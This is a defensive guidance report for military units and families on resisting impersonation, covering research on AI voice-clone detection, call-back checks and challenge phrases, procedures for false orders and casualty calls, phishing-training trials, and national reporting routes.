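Opting out of data brokers takes the most time and has the least certain result. If each request took ten minutes, one adult would need about 89 hours to contact all 533 companies in the Duke study. It makes more sense to start with the sites that appear when the household searches for its own information, and to use a state platform if the family qualifies. Brokers may later collect the same details again, so the family has to repeat the requests.

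A family cannot take back information that a stranger has already copied. But addresses and phone numbers go out of date, and military families move often, so the weeks after a move are a good time to keep the new address from spreading. Birth dates and children's names do not change, so a family should assume that strangers may already have them and should never accept them as proof that a caller is genuine.

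## Checking who is really calling or writing

Software can now copy a voice closely enough that most listeners accept it, so a familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. Service members and their families need checks that work no matter how convincing the caller sounds.

### Why listening is not enough

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people, each from two short recordings, and asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. The median listener said "same" for only 11% of the pairs that came from two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just agreeing to everything. The researchers had not told them that any voices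 might be synthetic, and someone answering the phone is unlikely to be thinking about AI either.

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even people listening for fakes missed about four clones in ten and rejected a third of the real voices.

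*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a lower figure: 1,290 listeners matched a clone with its real speaker in 59% of responses. But the same listeners matched two real recordings of one person only 69% of the time, so the clones did nearly as well as the real voices. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies between occasions. This will also happen on calls home from a deployment, so "he didn't sound like himself" is weak evidence of a fake.

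People may also be growing too suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. Players caught 71% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar 2021 study, but accepted only 64% of the real voices, down from 73%. They caught only 61% of the fakes made with commercial software. The players were volunteers who could replay each clip, so a person on a live call may do worse. In a unit, a soldier who is too suspicious may hang up on a real order.

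In a smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half with AI voices and half with human ones. Participants could answer "AI", "human" or "unsure", and "unsure" counted as wrong, so someone choosing among the three at random would have been right a third of the time. Of the 352 judgments, 132 (37.5%) were correct, which suggests that people could not tell the voices apart, rather than that they reliably mistook one for the other. Many took pauses and "um" as signs of a human, although the scripts for both kinds of voice included the same hesitations.

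Seeing the caller on video does not reliably help people detect an impersonation. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which people identified deepfakes correctly 55.5% of the time and did best with audio, at 62%. For videos of people talking, Barrington and colleagues found that reported accuracy ranged from slightly better than chance to 80% or more for speeches by well-known politicians. In the call to Senator Cardin, the fake foreign minister looked and sounded real to people who had met the actual minister.

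The FBI still advises people to look for distorted hands, odd shadows and lag, and to listen closely to tone and word choice, though it concedes that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. An obvious flaw is a good reason to end the call, but people should not trust a caller just because they notice no flaws.

### Familiar voices and distracted listeners

The few studies of familiar voices give little reason to expect that a wife would detect a clone of her husband's voice more reliably than a clone of a stranger's. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies, including one in which people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. In a preliminary study of 120 people, described in CREST's *synthetic celebs fabricated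 family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, listeners identified AI-generated clips 63% of the time for the more famous of two celebrities and about 73% of the time for the other. This may be because some listeners judged the clips by their opinion of the speaker instead of by the sound.

Close friends may notice something in a cloned voice that strangers miss. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of a friend's voice as no more trustworthy than real recordings, and sometimes less, whereas strangers tended to rate the clones higher. But the listeners were rating recorded samples, and vague unease may not stop someone from acting on an urgent call.

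*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment most like a real attack. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person received a scam call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's number. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive, though 14 participants are too few to estimate how often such a call would work.

Fear and distraction might make cloned voices harder to detect, but there is little evidence on this. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to tell real newsreaders' voices from clones. Doing a light memory task while listening did not generally reduce their accuracy, and watching related news footage improved it. A memory task is very different from hearing that a son is in surgery, so the study does not show how well a frightened parent would detect a clone.

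### Detection software

Software detects fake voices better than people do in laboratory tests. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 84% for voices from systems built like language models, a design common among freely available tools. The researchers tested their own institute's detector on clips from public collections, and Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice technology. Müller and Choong warn that detectors often perform poorly on fakes from software they were not trained on.

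There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and it is older. In an NPR experiment (Michigan Public, 2024), journalists sent 84 clips to three detection services. About half were real radio recordings, and the rest were clones of the same reporters saying the same words. Most of the services claimed more than 90% accuracy, but NPR concluded that technology was "no silver bullet". One of the three worked only with businesses, so a family could not have used it. The experiment also did not test live phone calls, and cloning has improved since.

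Neither test shows how well a product would work on a unit's calls in late 2026. False alarms are a particular worry. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a comparison in which several detectors accepted genuine voices less often than people did. A unit could first test a product on genuine calls, with the callers' consent. If the product flagged none of 300 calls, its underlying false-alarm rate would probably be below 1%.

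A headquarters might use speaker-recognition software to compare callers with a stored sample of its commander's voice, as some banks do with customers, but it should not treat a match as proof of identity. Tang and Groh warn that such a system would probably accept a clone, because a clone is designed to resemble the real voice. Speaker recognition can also perform much worse in conditions that differ from its tests, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

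### Ten clones among 10,000 calls

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 calls, 10 of which use a voice clone. A detector that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls would flag nine or ten clones and about 500 genuine calls. Only about one alarm in 54 would be real, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 1,000.

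Looking at what callers ask for works better. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 calls include a request that should trigger a check, such as a request to send troop movements or accept a new number, and all ten clones are among them. The table assumes each follow-up takes three minutes. The row for listeners uses the rates Barrington and colleagues measured.

| Method | Calls to follow up | Clones among them | Time |
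|---|---|---|---|
| Staff listen for AI on every call | About 3,260 | 6 | 163 hours |
| Detector on every call | About 509 | 9 or 10 | 25 hours |
| Check every sensitive request | 200 | 10 | 10 hours |
| Detector on sensitive requests only | About 19 | 9 or 10 | 1 hour |

The last method would miss every impostor who uses a human voice, and saving nine hours over 10,000 calls does not justify that. A detector may still help investigators examine a recording afterwards.

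### What each check can establish

Checking through a second channel works because an attacker who has copied a voice or stolen one account does not usually control a separate channel already known to be genuine. The FBI tells people to look up the supposed caller's number independently and call it. When someone they know writes from a new number or app, it advises confirming the change through a channel the two have used before.

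The number on the screen is not a reliable way to check who is calling. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the experiment. A faked caller number made people much more likely to give information away. But faking a number does not redirect calls made to it, so a mother who hangs up and dials her daughter's usual number will normally reach her daughter's phone. None of these studies tested how often calling back stops a fraud, so the case for it rests on official advice and this reasoning.

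A challenge phrase is a secret word or question that people agree on in advance to check a caller's identity. A voice clone can imitate how someone speaks, but its operator still has to know the secret word or answer. The FBI recommends a challenge phrase for families, and the Ukrinform column recommends one for Ukrainian soldiers. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* extends the advice to colleagues. Some families come up with the idea themselves. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind people and people with low vision, said that her family had agreed on code words after older people she knew received fake emergency calls.

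No published experiment seems to have tested whether people remember a challenge phrase months later, ask for it when frightened, or refuse a caller who gets it wrong. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* proposed code words after the scam calls but did not try them. The closest laboratory work is *PITCH* (2024), in which a company representative asks a suspicious caller to perform a vocal task. The task checks for flaws in cloning software rather than knowledge of a shared secret, and better software may eventually pass.

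A good code phrase does not appear anywhere online and is unrelated to pets, birthdays or home towns. The family should agree on it in person, not in a chat that an attacker might later read. The person who receives the call asks for the phrase and gives no hints, because an impostor who gets one relative to say it first can use it on the next. A family with a deaf member needs a version that works in writing or sign language. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested 80 people and found that their ability to detect fake audio depended on how much they could hear.

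Phishing-resistant logins protect accounts but don't protect conversations. A passkey or hardware key won't work on a fake site because it works only at the web address it was set up for. Google reported that none of its more than 85,000 employees lost a work account to phishing in the year or so after it began requiring hardware keys in 2017. This is one company's self-report with no comparison group, but the evidence for the other measures is weaker.

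| Measure | How it fails | What to do then | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-channel check | No signal or no answer; the attacker controls the second account too | Ask another person who can confirm; use a different kind of route | Official advice and reasoning |
| Challenge phrase | The caller has forgotten it; someone has leaked it; a captor forces him to say it | Call back; agree on a new phrase in person | Official advice and reasoning; no direct test found |
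| Phishing-resistant login | The service still accepts a texted code; malicious software is already on the device; the owner loses the key | Turn off weaker logins where possible; keep a spare key | Field data from one company |
| Check of linked devices | The attacker has already read the messages or has taken the whole account | Remove the device; warn contacts by another route | Official advice alone |
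| Listening for a fake | Clones sound real, and real callers sound odd | Do not rely on it | Laboratory studies, mostly unfavourable |

People forget phrases, so a wrong answer should lead to a call-back instead of ending the matter. A soldier who has just been in an accident may not remember a word he agreed on eight months earlier. A right answer is stronger evidence, but a call-back is still worthwhile if the request involves money, accounts or movements.

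### An urgent order from a commander

Suppose a duty clerk's private phone rings at 22:40. The caller sounds like the battalion commander and says his phone is broken. He asks the clerk to send the names and flight times of the advance party to this new number within ten minutes, without involving anyone else.

1. The clerk asks what exactly the caller wants and by when, and writes it down. He does not try to work out whether the voice is real.
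2. He says, "I'll confirm this and come straight back to you, sir," and ends the call. He does not ask for permission, because an impostor would refuse it.
3. He calls the commander on the number in the unit's own directory, or walks to his office. If the request came from the commander's real messaging account, he avoids that app altogether, since a thief could answer there.
4. If the commander doesn't answer, the clerk calls the next person on a short list of people who can confirm orders, such as the deputy or the duty officer.
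5. While he waits, he does only what he can undo. He can prepare the list of names without sending it.
6. If the order is genuine, he sends the list through an official system. If it is false, he reports it at once, because the caller may try another clerk next.

The procedure is most likely to fail because of rank. A clerk may know it well and still not dare to hang up on a lieutenant colonel. The commander has to solve that problem beforehand, because the clerk cannot solve it during the call. The commander could issue a written order that lets anyone end a call to confirm a request, whoever is calling, and protects them from punishment for the delay. The order would carry more weight if the commander occasionally made such a call himself and thanked the clerk for hanging up. None of the voice-clone studies discussed here measures how much such an order would help, so this suggestion rests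 on reasoning.

If a voice on the phone tells soldiers to take cover or leave a burning building, they should act first and check afterwards. Obeying a false order wastes a few minutes, but stopping to check a real one could get people killed. Soldiers should check first if the order is to open a gate, hand over weapons or send troops to an unfamiliar place, because obeying a false order of that kind could be fatal.

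A unit with no phone signal can fall back on a radio, a landline or a messenger. Armed forces already use challenges and replies to identify stations on the radio. Units should keep to those procedures for operations instead of inventing a shared word for a chat group, because a word that 200 people know will not stay secret for long.

A commander can also reduce the need for checks by never using private apps for orders. A LastPass employee ignored messages from a fake chief executive partly because they came outside normal business channels. A clerk can rely on the same clue only if his real commander always uses official channels for orders.

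### A call that a deployed relative is hurt

Families can recognise a false casualty call more easily if they know how the military delivers real news. The table describes the usual practice in the US armed forces. Procedures differ in other countries, and a unit should give families the current local procedure in writing before it deploys.

| News | Usual official route |
|---|---|
| A service member has died or is missing | Uniformed representatives visit the next of kin in person, often with a chaplain |
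| A service member is seriously hurt or ill | The service telephones the next of kin; the patient may also call if able |
| An emergency has happened at home | The family contacts the Red Cross, which confirms the facts and passes a message to the service member's command |

Red Cross emergency messages go from the family to the service member. The organisation confirms the emergency with, for example, a hospital or funeral home, and the commander decides whether to grant leave. The Red Cross does not tell families about military casualties, as it explained in its 2007 warning about false calls to families reporting such casualties.

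A spouse who calls the Red Cross on a number she knows will have to give details such as her husband's full name, unit and date of birth so that the message can reach him. A request for the same details is suspicious when it comes from a stranger who has called her.

News of an injury is harder to judge, because the real notice usually comes by telephone. A relative who receives such a call can take these steps:

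1. Write down the caller's name, office and account of what happened. Do not confirm that the service member is deployed, and give no Social Security number, date of birth or payment. Military doctors do not wait for a spouse to verify a number before they treat a patient.
2. Tell the caller that she will ring back through the unit, and hang up. A genuine official can accept this. An impostor will probably say that there is no time.
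3. Call the unit's contact at the home base or the service's casualty office, using a number she wrote down before the deployment.
4. If the voice seemed to be the service member's own, ask for the challenge phrase before hanging up, and call the unit whatever the answer.
5. Ask a friend or neighbour to stay with her while she waits. A second person can also make the call if she is too upset.
6. If the news is false, report the call to the unit and warn other families, who may be next on the caller's list.

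Trying to reach the service member directly may settle the matter in a minute, but a lack of reply doesn't show whether the claim is true. He may have no signal, and units sometimes cut off private communications after a casualty until the next of kin have been told, so a real incident and a well-timed lie can look the same from home.

The procedure fails if nobody answers the number at three in the morning, so someone in the unit should test it at night before the deployment. It can also fail for parents and unmarried partners, because the casualty office will normally contact only the people the service member has named and may refuse to tell others anything. Before leaving, the service member should update his emergency contact record and decide who will pass news to the rest of the family. For example, a mother who knows that her daughter-in-law would hear first can call her.

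A correct phrase can show a prisoner of war's family that the caller is really their son, but his captors may be telling him what to ask for. The family should therefore end the call without agreeing to anything and contact the official body responsible for prisoners.

### A request to link or move an account

Most requests of this kind come as a warning from supposed support staff, a message from a friend with a new number, or an invitation to join the unit's new chat group. The account owner should not scan a code, follow a link or send anyone a PIN while reading the message, whoever seems to have sent it.

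An account owner can easily check a warning about a suspicious login without replying, by closing the message and looking at the list of linked devices in the app's own settings. An unfamiliar computer or phone on the list is good evidence that someone else can read the messages. The owner should photograph the entry for the security officer, then remove the device and tell contacts by phone. If every device is familiar, the warning was probably bait, and the owner can report it.

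When a message from a new number reads "it's Dan, I've changed phones", the recipient should check through a second channel, by ringing Dan's old number or asking him in person. A reply from his old account in the same app is weaker evidence, because that account may be stolen. If the old number no longer works, a comrade who has seen Dan that day can confirm the change. Until the change is confirmed, the recipient should keep the new contact out of group chats.

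When a unit needs to move a group to another app, the commander can plan the move so that soldiers never have to trust a link. The commander announces the app, the date and the administrator in person or through an official system. Members then join by scanning a code on the administrator's screen, face to face. This might take 15 minutes for 30 people. People who are away can wait, or join after a phone call to a number already in the unit's directory. Anyone who later receives an invitation by message knows that it did not come from the unit.

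Service members and their families should secure their logins before an impersonation attempt, starting with email, because whoever controls a mailbox can often reset the passwords of other accounts. A passkey or hardware key is the best protection for email, with a spare key kept in a safe place. It will not protect a messaging app that registers users by phone number and a texted code. For such an app, the owner should turn on any extra registration PIN and check the linked devices once a month and after lending someone the phone.

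The list of linked devices does not show an attacker who has moved the whole account to another phone. In that case, the app has usually logged the owner out. Registering the number again often removes the attacker, though this may not work immediately if the attacker has set a PIN. Until then, the owner needs another way to reach the unit, which is a reason to keep at least two colleagues' phone numbers on paper as well as in the phone.

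## Training people and handling reports

Second-channel checks and challenge phrases only help people who remember to use them, and armed forces rely on training to make sure they do. The largest trials of security training concern phishing emails at work, and most suggest that training prevents few clicks. Units therefore also need to learn quickly about the attacks that succeed.

### A trial with 19,500 hospital staff

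*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. In 2023 the centre randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

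All staff also had to take a yearly security course. People who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year ago, and there was no significant link between recent training and failure. This comparison can't show how people who had never taken the course would behave. But earlier research suggests that the benefits of such courses fade within months, so if this one had worked, the recently trained should have done better.

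The training after a click lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, preventing about 17 clicks per 1,000 emails. Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14% of the untrained group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower for trained staff. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* gives the 1.7-point reduction as 2%, which readers could easily mistake for a relative reduction.

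Whether recipients were fooled depended far more on which email they received than on their training. 1.8% fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy.

The effect was small partly because few people read the training page. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and staff completed the training in only 24% of cases. Those who finished an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people in the same groups who didn't finish one. They may just have been more conscientious, but finishing a non-interactive lesson brought no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive one taught them something.

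This kind of training also reaches only people who click, and avoiding one email is weak evidence that someone will avoid the next. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

### A study in which failures halved

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result from 20 European companies with the same owner. Over 12 months, more than 1,300 employees received about 13,000 simulated emails. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. Employees who failed had to complete a short course before they went back to work, whereas the hospital staff could close the page.

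The study had no untrained comparison group and used January as the baseline, so anything else that changed during the year could have contributed to the fall. Success rates for the 31 emails ranged from zero to 36%, and a few that were easier to spot late in the year would have lowered the figure. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also conclude that people who failed a test and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. But their data show only that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail a second time. Many of them would have passed anyway, since only about 5% of all the emails succeeded. Someone with a 5% chance of failing each test has a 77% chance of passing the next five without any training.

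Newly joined employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures. They may not yet have known what a genuine company email looked like, and recruits in their first weeks of service have the same problem.

### Why the results differ

Records of simulated attacks are easy to misread even when the season and the email stay the same. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, reanalysed 17 campaigns that a US university ran between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for staff who had not clicked. Only staff who clicked saw the training page, and they were already more likely to click, so the difference does not show that the page doubled the risk.

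After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a click followed by the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the researchers could not separate the page's effect from the click's.

The increase almost disappeared after pages that appealed to emotions or simple rules of thumb and also urged people to report. With only 17 campaigns to compare, other differences between them may explain part of this. The increase was largest when the next email used the same kinds of persuasion, such as urgency or authority. A soldier who has fallen for a false order may therefore need practice with orders more than a general course on phishing.

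Randomly assigning people to a trained or untrained group avoids most of these problems, but such trials still produce conflicting results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Staff who were sent to a voluntary training page after a failure later took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, so it may have given them false confidence.

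A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that such training works by reminding people rather than by teaching them, and that making people complete it did not help. Compulsory lessons are therefore less likely to explain the good result in the European companies.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared a lecture, a lecture with exercises and no training at a US financial technology firm. It found no significant effect on clicks or reports, but the untrained group had only 462 people, too few to detect a difference as small as the one at the hospital.

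A Dutch trial with more than 10,000 ministry employees had more encouraging results. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) found that giving people information and letting them experience a simulated attack each substantially reduced the share who gave away their password. Doing both brought no greater benefit. What the trial measured may partly explain the difference, because someone can click a link out of curiosity and still refuse to enter a password.

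*Unannounced Phishing Exercises and Targeted Training* (Bliton, Norwood and Palka, 2011), a study by a defence contractor, seems to support repeated practice. An ordinary lesson did not help, but performance improved over nine months of surprise exercises with extra lessons for those who failed. All the groups received the exercises, so the improvement may have had other causes.

| Study | People | Untrained group | Main result |
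|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | More than 19,500 hospital staff | Yes | 1.7 percentage points fewer failures |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 company staff | Yes | Trained staff did worse |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 financial technology staff | Yes, but small | No significant effect |
| Baillon and colleagues | More than 10,000 ministry staff | Yes | Fewer people gave away passwords |
| Tóth and colleagues | More than 1,300 company staff | No | Failures fell from 8.5% to 4.2% |
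| Bliton and colleagues | 467 volunteers at a contractor | For the lesson, not for the exercises | Lesson had no effect; failures fell during the exercises |

A commander who has to run an annual course loses little by keeping it short and spreading brief reminders over the year. The San Diego researchers would rather spend the money on technical protection, such as password managers that work only on the correct site.

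### Cadets and a false colonel

Military evidence is older and weaker. EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* describes an exercise in spring 2004 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The organisers emailed 512 cadets in the name of a fictitious Colonel Robert Melville, asking them to follow a link and check their grades. His supposed office was on a seventh floor that did not exist. About 80% of the cadets clicked the link, including 90% of the first-years, all of whom had received four hours of security lessons.

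One cadet said that the email had looked suspicious but that a message from a colonel had to be legitimate. This supports the idea that rank stops soldiers from checking, but the exercise did not include a version of the email from a civilian sender, and worry about grades near the end of term could have produced much of the result.

The academy then tested nearly all its cadets twice. Dodge and Ferguson, in *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness*, report that the September 2004 test came before that year's training and the November 2005 test came within two weeks after training. The training seemed to make little difference, though the researchers could not be sure without an untrained group. Most of the cadets who failed said they had found the emails odd but responded anyway, so teaching them to notice more warning signs would not have solved that problem.

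Carver (2007), in *Educating Students on Information Assurance through Immersion and Operational Leadership*, is more optimistic about the same programme. West Point had made some cadets responsible for security in groups of about 120. When a cadet failed a test, the group's security officer explained the mistake in person, without punishment. In 2005, slightly more than half of first-year cadets failed, compared with slightly under 20% of final-year cadets. Older cadets also reported more of the emails, though reporting rates stayed very low.

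The mentoring may have helped, but final-year cadets had also had three more years to learn what genuine academy emails looked like. According to Carver, the academy taught cadets how to deal with questionable instructions in response to the excuse that somebody in authority had given the order. That training is the easiest of the academy's measures for a unit to copy. Soldiers could practise the sentence they will use to end a call from a supposed colonel.

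### Private phones, voices and romance

None of these trials tested training against a cloned voice, a romantic approach or a false recruiter. The experiments with scam calls and chatbots described earlier measured whether people were deceived, but did not test whether prior training would have protected them. Advice on training for such approaches is therefore based on reasoning and on evidence from email.

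The office results apply only partly to families, because a spouse with a private phone has none of the safeguards an employer can provide. An employer can test its staff every month, filter their email, add a reporting button and require a course. It can also put warnings on suspicious messages, which worked much better than training in the trial by Lain and colleagues. Staff clicked 3,964 times without warnings, 1,427 times with short warnings and 1,289 times with detailed ones.

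Some findings probably do carry over. People forget lessons, many of them are fooled by a message about something they care about, and avoiding one trick does not protect them from the next. But the office staff had a few seconds to look at an email, whereas a honey trap gives its target weeks to become attached. Training that barely changes whether people click is unlikely to make a soldier end a relationship, but it might persuade the soldier to mention the relationship to a friend, which would be useful.

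Surprise tests are a bad idea for families. A false call about a wounded husband would be cruel even if it taught his wife something, and she might hesitate if a real call came. An announced rehearsal avoids this. At a briefing before deployment, relatives can pair up. One reads a short script, posing as a hospital official, and the other practises ending the call and dialling the unit's number. This takes about ten minutes and also shows who has not saved the number.

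### Why one report matters more than a few clicks

Suppose an attacker emails 100 people in a unit, each of whom has a 3% chance of clicking regardless of what the others do. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting at least one click. Training that halved the click rate to 1.5%, a much larger reduction than the hospital achieved, would lower this chance only to about 78%. To get it below 10%, training would have to reduce the rate to about one click per 1,000 emails.

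Halving the click rate would still be worthwhile, because the average number of clicks would fall from 3 to 1.5 and fewer accounts would need repair. But an attacker may need only one stolen account to read a unit's group chat. The unit therefore has to assume that somebody will click, and it has to find out quickly when that happens.

Ordinary staff can report phishing emails quickly. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, with one very likely in the first five minutes. Rozema and Davis looked at each email in each training group and found that the first report came before the first click in 36–55% of cases.

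An early report only helps if somebody acts on it. If a security desk deletes the reported email from every mailbox before half of the likely clicks have happened, it prevents as many clicks as training that halves the click rate. The desk can also lock the accounts of people who have already clicked. It cannot delete messages from private phones, where the equivalent is a quick warning to everyone who may have received the same message.

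Reports to the unit will usually come from people who were not fooled. Only 6% of those who took a dangerous action in the Lain trial reported the email straight away. Most of the others probably did not realize anything was wrong. A security officer who receives one report should ask who else got the message, instead of waiting for the victims to come forward.

Staff can handle fast reporting without being overwhelmed. At the company in that trial, about 21,000 employees had a reporting button, and software sorted most of the emails they reported, leaving about 1.5 a day that needed a person's attention. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were thanked for a correct report or told it was correct went on to report more.

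Recruitment takes longer, but reporting it early is even more valuable. If the sailor Jinchao Wei confided in had told the Navy, investigators could have stepped in about 17 months earlier.

### What to do after a report

Whoever takes a report should deal with any immediate danger first. A soldier who has swallowed something an online contact sent him needs an ambulance, even if he feels well. Nobody should open or move a suspicious parcel. If the contact has proposed a meeting, the soldier should stay away and let investigators decide whether to reply.

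After that, the unit can work through five tasks. Their order may change, but the first should come before anyone deletes or blocks anything.

1. Preserve the evidence. Photograph the messages with another device, in case they vanish or the app alerts the sender to screenshots. Include the account name, telephone number, profile address, dates and payment details. Keep files and links without opening them again, and do not reset the phone.
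2. Secure the accounts. Start with email, from a device that the attacker has not touched, because a new password typed on an infected phone may go straight to the attacker. Then photograph and sign out unknown devices, and replace any recovery keys. If an attacker is still reading the messages, this should not wait for an investigator to arrive.
3. Warn contacts by telephone or in person. They need to know which account to distrust, since when, and what the impostor may ask for. They don't need to know that a colleague sent intimate photographs.
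4. Involve counterintelligence staff the same day if the contact asked about people, places, equipment or movements, offered money for information, or set a task. They may want to watch the account or compare it with other reports. The soldier should not keep the conversation going to catch the spy, because he could reveal more or put himself in danger.
5. Support the person. Somebody who has just learned that a two-month relationship was false may feel grief as well as shame, and a blackmailer may still be threatening to publish pictures. The unit should name one person who will stay in touch and who is not investigating the case, and get medical help at once if there is any sign of self-harm.

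Anyone who files a report should get a reply within a day, even if it only confirms that the right office has the report. Investigators often cannot say more, but people who hear nothing have little reason to report again.

### Reporting routes in the United States, Britain and Ukraine

The US Navy offers the most ways to report a threat. In its August 2026 notice, the Department of the Navy tells people to call 911 if a life is at risk and to contact base security or the local police about less urgent threats. It directs reports of other suspicious activity to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), through a field office, website or phone app. NCIS also runs a 24-hour threat centre, and Marines have their own reporting website. The list is thorough, but a frightened parent would struggle to choose from it.

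Ukraine has a simpler system. The SSU asks soldiers and civilians to report Russian approaches by telephone on 1516, by email or through a chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man". The chatbot runs on Telegram, where many of the recruiters also work. People who receive a suspicious message there can easily report it, but an impostor could set up a copy of the chatbot. Families should save the genuine chatbot's address in advance.

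In Britain the route depends more on who is reporting. Service personnel normally go to their unit's security officer or chain of command. Relatives can call the police (999 in an emergency, 101 otherwise) or contact MI5 through its website. A wife who suspects a friendly stranger is a spy may not feel that either is meant for her, so the unit's welfare staff should be ready to pass on her report.

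| Country | Life in danger | Suspicious contact | Likely difficulty for a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Navy and Marines) | 911 | NCIS office, website, app or 24-hour centre | Too many choices |
| United Kingdom | 999 | Unit security officer, police on 101 or MI5's website | Unsure whether the matter is serious enough |
| Ukraine | Police on 102 | SSU on 1516, by email or by chatbot | Telling the real SSU from an impostor |

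A unit in any of these countries can solve most of this with a card listing one phone number for emergencies and one for everything else. Whoever answers the second number passes the report to the right office. The card should also explain how to report anonymously, if the service allows it. Anonymous reports are better than none, but investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions or warn a person who is in danger.

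### How to treat people who report late

A soldier who has chatted with a stranger for two months has a reason to keep quiet if he expects punishment, and each week he waits makes his report look worse. Hostile services already exploit this fear, as when people posing as SSU officers in Ukraine threaten their targets with prosecution. A commander known to punish everyone who comes forward late makes such threats more believable.

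West Point's chief information officer made a similar argument in 2004 when he objected to a plan to scold cadets who clicked, saying it would damage their trust in his office. The academy chose mentoring instead, and Carver saw reporting rise. But no group of cadets faced punishment, so the exercise cannot show that leniency caused the rise. None of the trials discussed here measured whether fear of punishment delays reports of foreign contacts.

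There is also some evidence for strictness. Hydari and colleagues found that people who read the training page after a click were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. They suggest that mistakes without consequences may embolden people. Ho and colleagues report that in the 2024 follow-up to the Lain trial, emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked as well as training. But both findings concern clicks, and a threat could make people click less while also making them hide the clicks that still happen.

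There is also a moral argument for strictness. Someone who reports within an hour may feel cheated if a colleague who waited three months gets the same treatment, and others may have come to harm during those months. An offer of leniency could also attract people who confess only because they expect to be caught. But a strict rule does not guarantee prompt reports, as Korbein Schultz showed when he signed one and kept selling documents.

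The best compromise is to treat being deceived, reporting late and betraying secrets separately. No one should be punished for being deceived, or for reporting late if they come forward before the unit finds out and then tell the whole story. Knowingly selling secrets remains a crime, though an early confession can count in the person's favour. Commanders usually have no power to promise immunity from prosecution and should say so, because a broken promise would discourage others from reporting.

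The unit may still have to limit a person's access to secrets while it investigates. Soldiers will see this as a punishment unless somebody explains why and sets a date to review the restriction. For people who repeatedly fail phishing tests, stronger account protection is likely to achieve more than a reprimand. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which people who had failed at least five times kept failing more often than their coworkers even after intensive training.

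### Measuring more than clicks

Click rates are easy to manipulate. In the San Diego trial, a manager could have cut the rate from 30.8% to 1.8% without training anyone by replacing the email about vacation policy with the one about an Outlook password. In small units, the rate can also change a lot by chance. If 100 soldiers each have a 3% chance of clicking, a test produces three clicks on average, but about one test in five produces one or none, so a fall from three clicks to one may be due to chance.

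Measures of how the unit responds are more useful, because they cover the part of an attack that training cannot prevent.

| Measure | Starting point from the trials | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first report | Probably within five minutes when 100 people get the email | Obvious fakes get quick reports |
| Whether the first report comes before the first click | 36–55% of cases | One test in a small unit says little |
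| Share of people fooled who report it themselves | 6% at once | Few people are fooled, so several tests must be combined |
| Time from the first report to a warning | None | The warning may reach soldiers but not families |
| Share of duty staff who call back to confirm an odd order | None | Staff may recognise the exercise |

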